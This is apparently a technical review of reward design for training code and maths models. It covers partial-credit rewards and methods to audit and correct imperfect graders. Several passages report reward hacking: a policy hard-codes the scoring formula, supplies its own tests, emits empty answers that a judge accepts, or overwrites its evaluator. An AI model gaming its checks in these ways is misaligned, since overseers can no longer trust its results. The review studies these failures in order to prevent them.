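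In the GRPO runs with the DeepSeek model, the partial-credit (pass-rate) reward was clearly ahead of the binary reward early in training, but the lead had disappeared by the end. The early lead was much weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies small differences between partly correct programs while full solutions are rare. The lead probably faded because a better policy produces more full solutions, so the binary reward also provides a useful signal.

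The pass-rate reward did not help the model solve the hardest problems either. After the GRPO runs with the DeepSeek model, both versions failed on the same 774 training problems in every sampled attempt. Their results differed on only 97 of the 3,521 problems.

Two refinements also failed to beat the binary reward's 40.6% on pass@1. Giving harder tests more weight produced 40.4%, and using the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps before switching to binary produced 40.6%. The switch avoided most or all of the loss on pass@16, with a score of 57.8%. A short warm-up with partial credit therefore seems harmless, but it brought no lasting gain.

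### Updates that pull in opposite directions

The pass-rate reward did provide more varied feedback. Among groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different values. Li and colleagues therefore examined which way the resulting updates moved the policy.

They took an early checkpoint and found 392 problems on which no rollout was fully correct but DeepSeek-R1 could write a correct reference solution. For each problem, they made one small update from the group's pass-rate advantages and measured the change in the reference solution's log-probability:

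$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

Here x is the problem, y_full is the reference solution, and π_θ and π_θ′ are the policy before and after the update. A positive Δ means the update made the correct solution more likely.

Across the 392 problems, Δ was mostly near zero. When the researchers updated on one rollout at a time, some rollouts raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled within a group. Adding a correct solution to the group made Δ clearly positive, but this result is less informative because the added program was a rewritten version of the same reference solution. The measure also leaves out other correct solutions that the policy might be more likely to write.

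To explain the cancellation, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference and classify the mistake. They counted programs as helpful if they were close to the reference and easy to repair, and as harmful if they used a different core algorithm, were too slow or fitted only the tests. In one problem, each output was the product of all the other numbers in a matrix, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that divided enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. It received a higher advantage than a program that took a more useful approach but had a logical error.

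Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs. In 36.5% of these, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In the rest, the helpful program did at least as well, so the pass rate was a somewhat useful but unreliable guide.

The researchers also report that 57.4% of the 392 groups had a harmful program with a positive advantage and a helpful one with a negative advantage. This figure is less stable, falling to 41.9% when the judge could no longer see the pass rates and to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Conflicts are evidently common, but the measured rate depends heavily on how the judge classifies the programs.

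### Too many easy tests

Wang and colleagues agree that the raw pass rate is a poor reward, but they think weighting the tests better can fix it. They blame the large number of easy tests. A test counted as easy if over 80% of Qwen3-8B's programs passed it before training. On 53% of the problems in TACO, more than 90% of the tests were easy. A program can therefore earn a high pass rate without passing the few difficult tests.

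Their method, VeRPO, gives each test its own weight. Let ρ_j be the share of the group's programs that pass test j, and let N_j be a smoothed count of the tests with a similar pass rate. Apart from a small constant in the denominator, the weight is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{N_j}$$

A program's partial credit is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. Each weight is a fraction whose numerator gives hard tests more weight and whose denominator stops a hundred similar tests from counting a hundred times as much as one.

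An example from the paper has 100 easy tests, each with a 95% pass rate, and 10 hard tests, each with a 20% pass rate. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| How the tests count | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally (pass rate) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| By difficulty | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| By difficulty and number of similar tests | 0.14 | 0.41 |

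Only comparisons within a row matter. Weighting tests by difficulty alone still puts A ahead because there are so many easy tests, but B comes out ahead if the weights also correct for the number of easy tests.

The paper attributes the problem to easy tests dominating the group's average reward. That can't be the full explanation, because a test that every rollout passes adds the same amount to each reward and to the average, so it cancels out of the advantages. Easy tests distort the ranking when some rollouts fail many of them together, as B does.

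VeRPO adds this partial credit to a binary reward for solving the whole problem. In the main experiments, the model had up to four attempts per problem and, after each attempt, saw feedback from running its program. The table gives pass@1 on Codeforces contest problems and on LiveCodeBench.

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.61% | 30.50% |
| Binary, VeRPO's version | 34.68% | 30.64% |
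| Pass rate alone | 29.41% | 29.64% |
| Difficulty weights alone | 35.23% | 30.28% |
| VeRPO's weights alone | 37.62% | 31.14% |
| Pass rate + binary | 35.75% | 32.00% |
| Difficulty weights + binary | 35.11% | 30.57% |
| VeRPO's weights + binary | 40.44% | 33.07% |

The raw pass rate alone did worse than either binary reward, which fits Li's results. Combining it with a binary reward worked slightly better than using the binary reward alone. VeRPO's weights improved the combined reward further, but without the correction for the number of similar tests, weighting by difficulty did no better than the raw pass rate.

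Partial credit accounts for only part of the full VeRPO method's 8.83-point lead over standard GRPO on Codeforces. VeRPO with a binary reward that shrinks slightly with each extra attempt was already 3 points ahead. The full method's average lead across six benchmarks was also smaller, at 3.12 points with several attempts and 1.26 points with a single attempt, which was the setting Li used.

Li and colleagues' failed attempt at weighting does not directly test VeRPO, because they sorted the tests into three fixed difficulty levels before training, whereas VeRPO recalculates the weights from each new group. They also never gave the policy partial credit and a binary reward at the same time.

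### Stopping at the first failure

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the squared reward to train models that check and revise their own programs. Squaring makes later tests worth more. Raising m from 5 to 6 out of 10 adds 0.11 to the reward, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 0.19. The researchers argue that this discourages the policy from exploiting the early tests. The argument holds only if the later tests are harder, so a developer who uses this reward should order the tests deliberately. In the grid problem, moving the walled grids to the front would cut the reward for a program that ignores walls from 0.64 to 0.

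They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 with three rewards on the same data and tested it on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

| Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Binary | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Linear | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

This is the strongest result in favour of partial credit without a binary component. The linear reward produced most of the gain, and squaring it added about 2 points. The test sets have only 167 and 175 problems, and the paper gives one result per reward, so the advantage of squaring is less certain than that of partial credit.

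The binary run barely improved on the untrained model, and the training data may explain why. About half of the prompts contained an earlier program for the model to revise. In 1,471 of these, the model had to recheck a program without seeing an error message, and 1,101 of those programs were wrong. Fu and colleagues note that successful corrections are rare in such cases, which often leaves GRPO with a weak signal. Partial credit had more room to help here than on data where the policy regularly finds full solutions.

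### DeepCoder's strict rule

DeepCoder's developers chose an all-or-nothing reward for their 14-billion-parameter model. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a program earned a reward only if it passed the problem's 15 hardest tests within 6 to 12 seconds. The developers judged difficulty by input length.

VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that the rule was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only simple edge cases. A program that memorises 14 of the 15 answers earns nothing under DeepCoder's rule, whereas partial credit would reward it for each one.

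Choosing only the longest inputs can miss bugs that appear on small ones, such as an empty list.

A faulty test that rejects every program makes a problem useless under an all-or-nothing reward but does little harm under a pass-rate reward, since every rollout loses the same amount. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained DeepCoder, found that flawed or missing tests in popular collections could destabilise training, so they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test.

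To deal with groups that give no signal, Agentica filtered some of the problems by difficulty before training, according to its model documentation, *DeepCoder 14B Preview*. The model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6%. A strict reward can therefore work well on suitable problems, but without a matching run on partial credit, we can't tell whether strictness caused the gain.

### Credit for intermediate steps

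Partial credit can also reward progress before a program passes any test. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used this scale for a small coding model:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Is valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of K tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/K |

The scale addresses a problem found in earlier tests of several models, where about a quarter of failures were programs that printed nothing, often because they calculated a value and never displayed it. A binary reward gives such a program the same score as one with a syntax error. But under this scale, a program containing only `print(0)` earns 0.6 on every problem, more than half of the maximum. The tags-only reward for maths answers had a similar weakness.

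The evidence for the scale is very weak. The pilot tested each model on 20 prompts. The best trained version wrote valid Python for 60% of them, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, but it passed at least one test on only one prompt. Two other trained versions wrote valid Python less often than the starting model. The pilot did not include a run with a binary reward for comparison.

The published average rewards don't fit the scale either. The functional score made up 60% of the total reward and the security score 40%, and every program got full marks for security. If 60% of programs are valid Python, the average total must be at least 0.47, but the paper gives 0.41. The evaluation may have used a different functional score. Sijwali and Saha describe the results as a pilot and call for a larger test with a binary baseline.

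In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) designed a safer scale for partial credit. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write programs that train machine-learning models for 12 competition tasks. A program could fail because it never loaded the data or because it saved its predictions in the wrong place, and both failures would get the same reward if it were based only on the final score.

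The researchers had a language model insert print statements into each program to mark steps such as loading the data and training the model. A failed program started at −10 and gained 0.1 for each marker that appeared in its output. A program that produced a valid submission received its actual score instead, usually between −1 and 1. With five or so markers, a failed program could reach only about −9.5, so completing the early steps could not compete with a working solution. (One task used an error measure that can exceed 10. With its sign reversed, a very bad valid submission could score below a failed program.)

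A separate, frozen copy of the model inserted the markers. If the policy had inserted them itself, it could have earned credit by printing "loaded data" without loading anything. Using a frozen copy removes the policy's direct incentive to write markers, but a grader that searches the output for fixed phrases would still accept any that the policy happened to print. Adding a random code to each program's markers would prevent this.

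In the three tasks for which Yang and colleagues show a comparison, average scores rose faster with the markers. Without them, training runs more often failed to produce any valid program. In another task, finding the words that express a tweet's sentiment, the policy trained on the final score alone stopped using machine learning. It coded the scoring formula directly and searched the test inputs for the best phrase.

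These runs used PPO. Under GRPO, the small size of the marker rewards would offer less protection, as with verl's 0.1 bonus for format.

### When partial credit is worth trying

Partial credit helps most when full solutions are rare. To check this, the developer can sample a few hundred groups of rollouts from the starting policy and count the groups in which every rollout fails. If most groups already contain a full solution, partial credit mainly weakens the reward for full solutions. If most contain none, sampling more rollouts per problem or using easier problems may produce enough full solutions without changing the reward.

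The tests also need to vary in difficulty and distinguish useful progress from shortcuts. If programs tend to pass every test or fail every test, the pass rate adds little to a binary reward. If nearly all the tests are easy, the raw pass rate favours programs like the ones that ignore walls, and weighting the tests as VeRPO does is a better choice, although no weighting can reward a program for handling a case that the tests leave out. Reading the highest-scoring failed programs in a few dozen groups is a quick way to check whether they are close to a solution.

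Finally, the intermediate steps must be hard to fake. Before training, the developer can grade worthless programs, such as one that prints 0 and one that hard-codes the answers to the easiest tests. If these programs earn a substantial reward, the policy can learn to write them, much as Egashira's policies learned to give nearly correct sums instead of correct ones.

If partial credit passes these checks, the evidence favours combining it with a binary reward, as VeRPO does. Progress should be measured by the share of programs that pass every test, with one attempt per problem and with several, because partial credit can raise the training reward even when no more programs pass every test.

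Li and colleagues did not test bug fixes in existing software, where most tests usually pass before anyone changes the code. A patch that does nothing would therefore receive most of a pass-rate reward. Partial credit for bug fixes should count only the tests that fail on the original code, and a patch that breaks any other test should receive nothing.

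## Measuring a grader's errors before and during training

A grader's error rates depend on the answers it grades, so a developer can't look them up. Rates measured on another model's answers, or on the same policy's answers 500 steps earlier, may be wrong for the current policy. An audit estimates the rates by comparing a sample of the grader's verdicts with trusted ones.

### An audit in five steps

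1. Run the grader on every reference answer and on harmless rewrites of it, as in Xin's test. For programs, run the reference solutions through the tests. Repair whatever fails before going further.
2. Sample rollouts from the policy itself, using the prompt and sampling settings planned for training.
3. Draw one random sample from the accepted rollouts and another from the rejected ones. A trusted grader judges both without seeing the original verdicts.
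4. Split the results by difficulty and by type of answer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as training proceeds.

Step 3 needs two samples because a grader can do well on correct answers and badly on wrong ones. *KernelAudit* (2026) tested six automatic checkers for GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The checkers wrongly rejected 5% to 12% of the correct kernels, but they accepted 43% to 81% of the wrong ones in the paper's natural collections. The checker with the fewest wrong rejections also accepted the most wrong kernels.

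The trusted verdicts can come from people, or from a stronger model whose work people check. Zhu and Kang used the second approach to find correct answers among those marked wrong. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, and Math-Verify compared the stored answer with that list. A GPT-5 judge then rechecked the answers that matched nothing on the list. The researchers read 100 of the results, added any mistakes they found to the judge's instructions, and drew a new sample for the next round. The new sample matters because a judge corrected on one set of examples will look good on that set.

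Before building this procedure, they read 20 of the answers and found 8 (40%) correct. The full check found that 16.4% were correct, so the sample of 20 was large enough to reveal the fault but too small to measure it accurately.

### A worked audit

In a hypothetical audit, the policy produces 10,000 rollouts and the grader accepts 4,000. A trusted grader checks 200 of the accepted rollouts and finds 6 wrong. It also checks 200 of the rejected rollouts and finds 20 correct. Applying each sample's error rate to the group it came from gives an estimate of the grader's errors across all 10,000 rollouts.

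| | Rollouts | Errors in 200 checks | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4,000 | 6 (3%) | 3,880 | 120 |
| Rejected | 6,000 | 20 (10%) | 600 | 5,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 4,480 | 5,520 |

The error rates follow from the last two columns:

$$f_+ = \frac{120}{5{,}520} \approx 2.2\% \qquad f_- = \frac{600}{4{,}480} \approx 13.4\% \qquad J \approx 1 - 0.022 - 0.134 = 0.84$$

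The 3% in the table is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, not the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts.

With samples of this size, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval is about 1.4% to 6.4% for the accepted sample and 6.6% to 14.9% for the rejected one. That puts the false positive rate between about 1% and 4.5%, the false negative rate between 9% and 19%, and J between 0.79 and 0.90. Most of the uncertainty about J comes from the rejected sample. Checking 400 more rejected answers would narrow J's margin from ±0.053 to about ±0.035, but checking 400 more accepted answers would narrow it only to ±0.050.

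### What zero errors in 300 checks can rule out

If the trusted grader checks 300 accepted answers and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all accepted answers are wrong. This is because, if a share e were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no errors are found, the limit is 3 divided by the number of checks. Zhu and Kang found no errors in their last 100 checks, so their limit was 3%.

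A clean sample can't rule out a rare exploit. If one accepted answer in 1,000 uses a trick, a sample of 300 will miss it 74% of the time. The 4,000 accepted rollouts would contain about four examples, and training could make the trick more common.

The 1% limit also assumes that the checks are independent. If the 300 answers come from 38 problems, with about eight rollouts each, and errors cluster as strongly as Xin measured, they provide about as much information as 65 independent checks, and the limit rises to about 4.5%. Taking one rollout per problem avoids this clustering.

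A random sample cannot contain tricks that the policy has not tried yet, so the developer should also test the grader on deliberately worthless answers, such as an empty answer, a single punctuation mark, a copy of the question or a list of guesses. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic openings raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the grader and to 14.6% with GPT-4o.

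### Splitting the results

An average can hide a type of answer that the grader hardly ever accepts. Suppose that 150 of the 200 rejected answers in the worked audit were plain numbers and 50 were intervals. Of the 20 wrongly rejected answers, 3 were numbers and 17 were intervals. If the accepted pile contains 3,700 numbers and 300 intervals, with 3% of each wrong, the rates are very different:

| Answer type | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
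|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.95 |
| Interval | 0.9% | 64% | 0.35 |

A developer who saw only the 13.4% average might accept the grader as moderately strict, but the policy would earn little reward for solving interval problems. The 64% rejection rate for correct intervals comes from only 50 checks, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval is above half.

Problem difficulty can affect a grader's error rate as much. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that had no reference answers and rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

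### Repeating the audit

The same grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a strong one. Gupta and Joshi note that this was measured outside reinforcement learning, and that a similar change in error rates during training is still a hypothesis for graders with a reference answer. But Huang's failed run showed a sharp change of this kind after 450 steps, so auditing the grader only before training is not enough.

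Auditing only new rollouts also has a drawback. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied graders with several components, such as one that checks the format and another that checks the answer. Some developers might test the format component by how well its scores separate successful rollouts from failed ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. A perfect format component has an AUC of 1 if every failure is a format failure, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

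As the policy masters the format, most of the remaining failures have the right format and the wrong answer. If q is the share of such failures, a perfect format checker can only guess on them, so

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\times 1 + q\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

On GSM8K, training raised the share of rollouts with a boxed answer from 42% to 98%, and q rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The format component's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the component still separated successes from unboxed failures almost perfectly.

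If a developer retrained the component because of this score, the training data would contain almost no format failures. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, such retraining damaged a working component, and keeping earlier failures in the data prevented the damage. The developer can avoid this problem by judging each component on its own task. For any grader, checked rollouts from earlier audits are worth keeping so that the developer can grade them again whenever the grader changes.

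### Signs of a faulty grader during training

Between audits, the training log can reveal problems if a trusted grader also scores a few rollouts at regular intervals to give an oracle reward.

| Sign | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while oracle reward stalls or falls | The policy is exploiting a false positive | Find what the accepted wrong answers share, close the loophole and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
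| Length or format changes suddenly | The grader rewards or rejects a feature of style | Read rollouts from before and after the change, then correct the rule or give the grader only the final answer |
| Many groups are all rejected | The grader is too strict, or the problems are too hard | Recheck some of these groups, then loosen the rule or choose easier problems |
| Many groups are all accepted | The grader is too lenient, or the problems are too easy | Recheck some of these groups, then tighten the rule or choose harder problems |
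| Correct answers turn up among the rejected | The rule misses equivalent forms, or the reference is wrong | Improve normalisation, add a second check or correct the reference |

For the first sign, the trend in the gap is more informative than its size. Weak tests inflated the reward in Zhang's MBPP runs, but the share of false positives stayed steady. In Huang's failed run, by contrast, the gap suddenly widened.

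A policy can also learn to exploit the grader much sooner than in Huang's run. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 maths runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted. In another study, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". An audit every few hundred steps would have come too late in the first case, but counting empty or identical answers would have revealed both problems with almost no extra work.

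In the study with empty answers, the researchers fine-tuned the judge to reject the strings it had wrongly accepted. Over ten runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42, and across two datasets it prevented all eight collapses. However, a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Changes in length are harder to interpret, since successful training can also make answers longer. In Zhu and Kang's runs with wrong references, answers were 5% to 24% shorter than in runs with correct references. Entropy, the usual measure of variety in the policy's word choice, is no more reliable, and Gupta and Joshi advise against using it to judge whether training is healthy.

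Training isn't necessarily safe just because a warning sign has faded. In one study in the survey, a policy that could overwrite its own evaluator tried to do so, failed and gave up, but later succeeded, and its rate of cheating reached 99.9%.

If the software uses dynamic sampling, the developer should count uniform groups before the filter removes them, and record all-accepted and all-rejected groups separately.

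### Using trusted checks to reverse an exploit

When trusted checks take too many resources to run on every rollout, the developer has to choose which ones to check. Estimating error rates requires a random sample. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that checking the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts first works better than random selection for stopping an exploit.

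GRPO reinforces a wrong answer that the grader accepts more strongly when fewer other rollouts in its group are rewarded. If two of eight rollouts are rewarded, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, but if six are rewarded, each of the six gets only +0.58.

The reward given to a caught answer matters too. Suppose both accepted rollouts in the first group are exploits. Changing their rewards from 1 to 0 makes all eight rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. Changing them to −1 reverses every advantage, so the update discourages the exploit. In general, if accepted answers get a reward of a and rejected ones get b, the corresponding reward for a caught answer is 2b − a.

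Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the policy could earn the reward by supplying its own test function. At the start, 24% of rollouts did so. At each step, they checked up to a third of the accepted rollouts. This rule cut the share of cheating rollouts to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty, checking random groups left the share at 36% to 52%, and checking random single rollouts left it at 46% to 56%. The rule also needed about half as many checks, because the number of accepted rollouts fell as the cheating stopped.

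These runs lasted only 40 steps and assumed that the trusted check was reliable. They also started from a policy that already cheated often, so they don't show how well the rule works against an exploit that is still rare.

### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If the errors are random and the audit has measured their rates, a developer can also adjust the rewards mathematically. Let r̃ be the grader's reward, 1 or 0, and r* the reward from a perfect grader. The backward correction, which both Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and El Mansouri and colleagues use, replaces r̃ with

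$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_+}{J}$$

The average of r̃ is f₊ + J r*, so the average of the corrected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r^*] = \frac{(f_+ + J\,r^*) - f_+}{J} = r^*$$

With the rates from the worked audit, the reward is about 1.16 for an accepted answer and about −0.03 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be under a perfect grader. Individual rewards are still noisy, and dividing by a small J magnifies that noise.

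The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It weights each answer's contribution to the gradient, and one set of weights that works is f₋ for an accepted answer and f₋ − 1 for a rejected one. The average weights are then

$$\text{correct: } (1-f_-)f_- + f_-(f_- - 1) = 0$$

$$\text{wrong: } f_+f_- + (1-f_+)(f_- - 1) = -J$$

Correct answers get an average weight J higher than wrong ones, so the average update is J times the one from a perfect grader. In the worked audit, accepted answers get a weight of +0.134 and rejected answers get −0.866. If the grader instead rejected 70% of correct answers, the weights would be +0.7 and −0.3. The penalty for rejected answers would be smaller because a rejection from such a strict grader is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

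Random errors don't change the average direction of the update, so neither correction changes it. The forward weights equal the ordinary reward minus a constant, 1 − f₋, so in a simple policy gradient they affect only the gradient's noise. If the software then subtracts the group average, the constant cancels and the correction has no effect. According to Gupta and Joshi, this is why Cai and colleagues apply both of their corrections after group normalisation.

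The backward correction has a similar limit. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels it completely. Under Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is the same as giving the reward more weight. The extra weight can help when training penalizes moving away from the starting model, as in El Mansouri's runs. Without such a penalty, random errors affect only learning speed in Rad and colleagues' theory, so the correction could at best restore that speed.

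To make the correction work under GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under a perfect grader. The estimate is unreliable with their groups of five rollouts. With one of their graders, the estimated variance is negative when four of the five answers are accepted. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive number, which can make that group's advantages very large.

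### Gains with real graders

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction with three existing reward models as graders, counting a positive score as acceptance. The table shows accuracy under Dr. GRPO on GSM8K and on APPS, a collection of programming problems.

| Policy and test | Grader | False positive / false negative rate | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% / 32.4% | 72.61% | 74.88% |
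| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% / 39.2% | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% / 32.4% | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% / 39.2% | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% / 23.3% | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% / 23.3% | 8.55% | 8.68% |

All six comparisons favour the correction, but the smaller gains could be chance. The paper's GRPO experiments indicate roughly how much results vary. Correcting the rewards but keeping the ordinary standard deviation should have given the same advantages as no correction, yet accuracy was 3.65 points lower with one grader and 0.76 points higher with the other. El Mansouri and colleagues read the drop as evidence that both parts of their method are necessary, but random variation between runs is a simpler explanation. A run with a weaker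 penalty and no correction would have shown whether the error rates were needed.

The error rates were measured on a fifth of the training problems, which were set aside and had half of their correct answers altered, for example by changing numbers. They were not measured on the policy's rollouts. A model's own mistakes are often more plausible than an altered number, so the false positive rates on rollouts may be higher than those measured.

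The paper also gives a sample size that keeps the estimate of J within a relative error δ, with a probability of at least 1 − η:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

Here m is the number of correct answers to check, and also the number of wrong answers to check. For an error of 10% at 95% confidence, m is about 1,240 when J is 0.84 and about 9,700 when J is 0.3, so poor graders need much larger audits. The bound is cautious, since the 400 checks in the worked audit already gave a margin of about 6%.

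Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending some of the rule's rejections to a small model. Gupta and Joshi put the share at about 10%. They report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward with real graders. When the researchers made false negatives depend on the answer's format, the model scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. Uncorrected noise also hurt one model's performance outside mathematics, lowering its score on a set of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9.

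### Where the corrections fail

Both derivations assume random errors. If a grader always rejects the correct answer "12 cm" and always accepts the wrong answer "−12", the backward correction gives "−12" a reward of 1.16 and "12 cm" a reward of −0.03. The adjustment depends only on the grader's verdict, so it can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one with the same verdict.

Using separate rates for each type of answer would restore some of the weight that interval problems had lost. In the worked audit, the correction would multiply the advantages by about 1.05 for plain numbers and 2.8 for intervals. But it can't help a group in which the grader rejects every rollout. El Mansouri and colleagues leave separate rates to future work.

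The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong maths references and did no better on the human mistakes in BIRD. Models trained with the correction on BIRD's original examples were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the repaired examples. For GPT-OSS-120B, the correction was significantly worse than plain GRPO. When an audit finds a pattern in the errors, it is therefore better to repair the grader or the data than to adjust the gradient.

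### Remedies tested in 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, compares the remedies that researchers have tried.

| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the gradient | Random errors, format-dependent false negatives, real reward models | Needs error rates and fails on wrong references |
| Stronger graders | False negatives of rules, exploited judges | Cost extra computing, and papers rarely give their false positive rates |
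| Training judges to resist tricks | Known trigger phrases | One pairing of policy and judge |
| Structural checks, such as Helff's renaming test | Specific shortcuts | Work for one kind of task |
| Repairing data and tests | Wrong references, weak tests | Covers only what someone has audited |
| Securing the test environment | Altered or bypassed graders | Tested mostly in evaluation, not training |
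| Occasional use of a trusted grader | Plateaus and collapses | The policy keeps using the trigger |
| Detecting exploitation | The start of cheating, rewritten tests | Mostly detects the problem without preventing it |
| Combining several judges | Judges that make the same mistakes | Not tested in training |

Researchers have tested almost every remedy against just one kind of grader error. Only seven studies tried a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No remedy has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together, so a developer has to identify which kinds of error the grader makes before choosing a remedy.

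### What researchers should report

Gupta and Joshi also propose a list of things that every training study should publish:

- The grader's exact version and extraction settings, with the grader used for the final evaluation named separately.
- Both error rates, or J with an interval, measured on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.
- The results of deliberate attempts to fool any model-based grader.
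- An oracle reward alongside the training reward.
- Scores from the final checkpoint as well as the best one, for one attempt and for several, with repeated runs.
- Results for more than one model family, on benchmarks newer than the models, with random rewards and format-only rewards as controls.
- Checked reference answers, and the grader's verdicts and code.

Several influential results don't meet every item on this list. Huang's tables give only the best checkpoint of each run, and El Mansouri and colleagues used a single random seed. The list doesn't specify a sample size, but two samples of 200 are enough to estimate J to within about 0.05 for a grader like the one in the worked audit.

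The request for more than one model family matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Results with Qwen can also mislead. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, the same model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

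Other models may also respond differently to exploitable errors. In one study, six models first learned from examples that included a little cheating and then went through reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models began to cheat heavily, while the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. A developer who has found an error rate safe for one policy therefore needs to test it again before relying on it for another.
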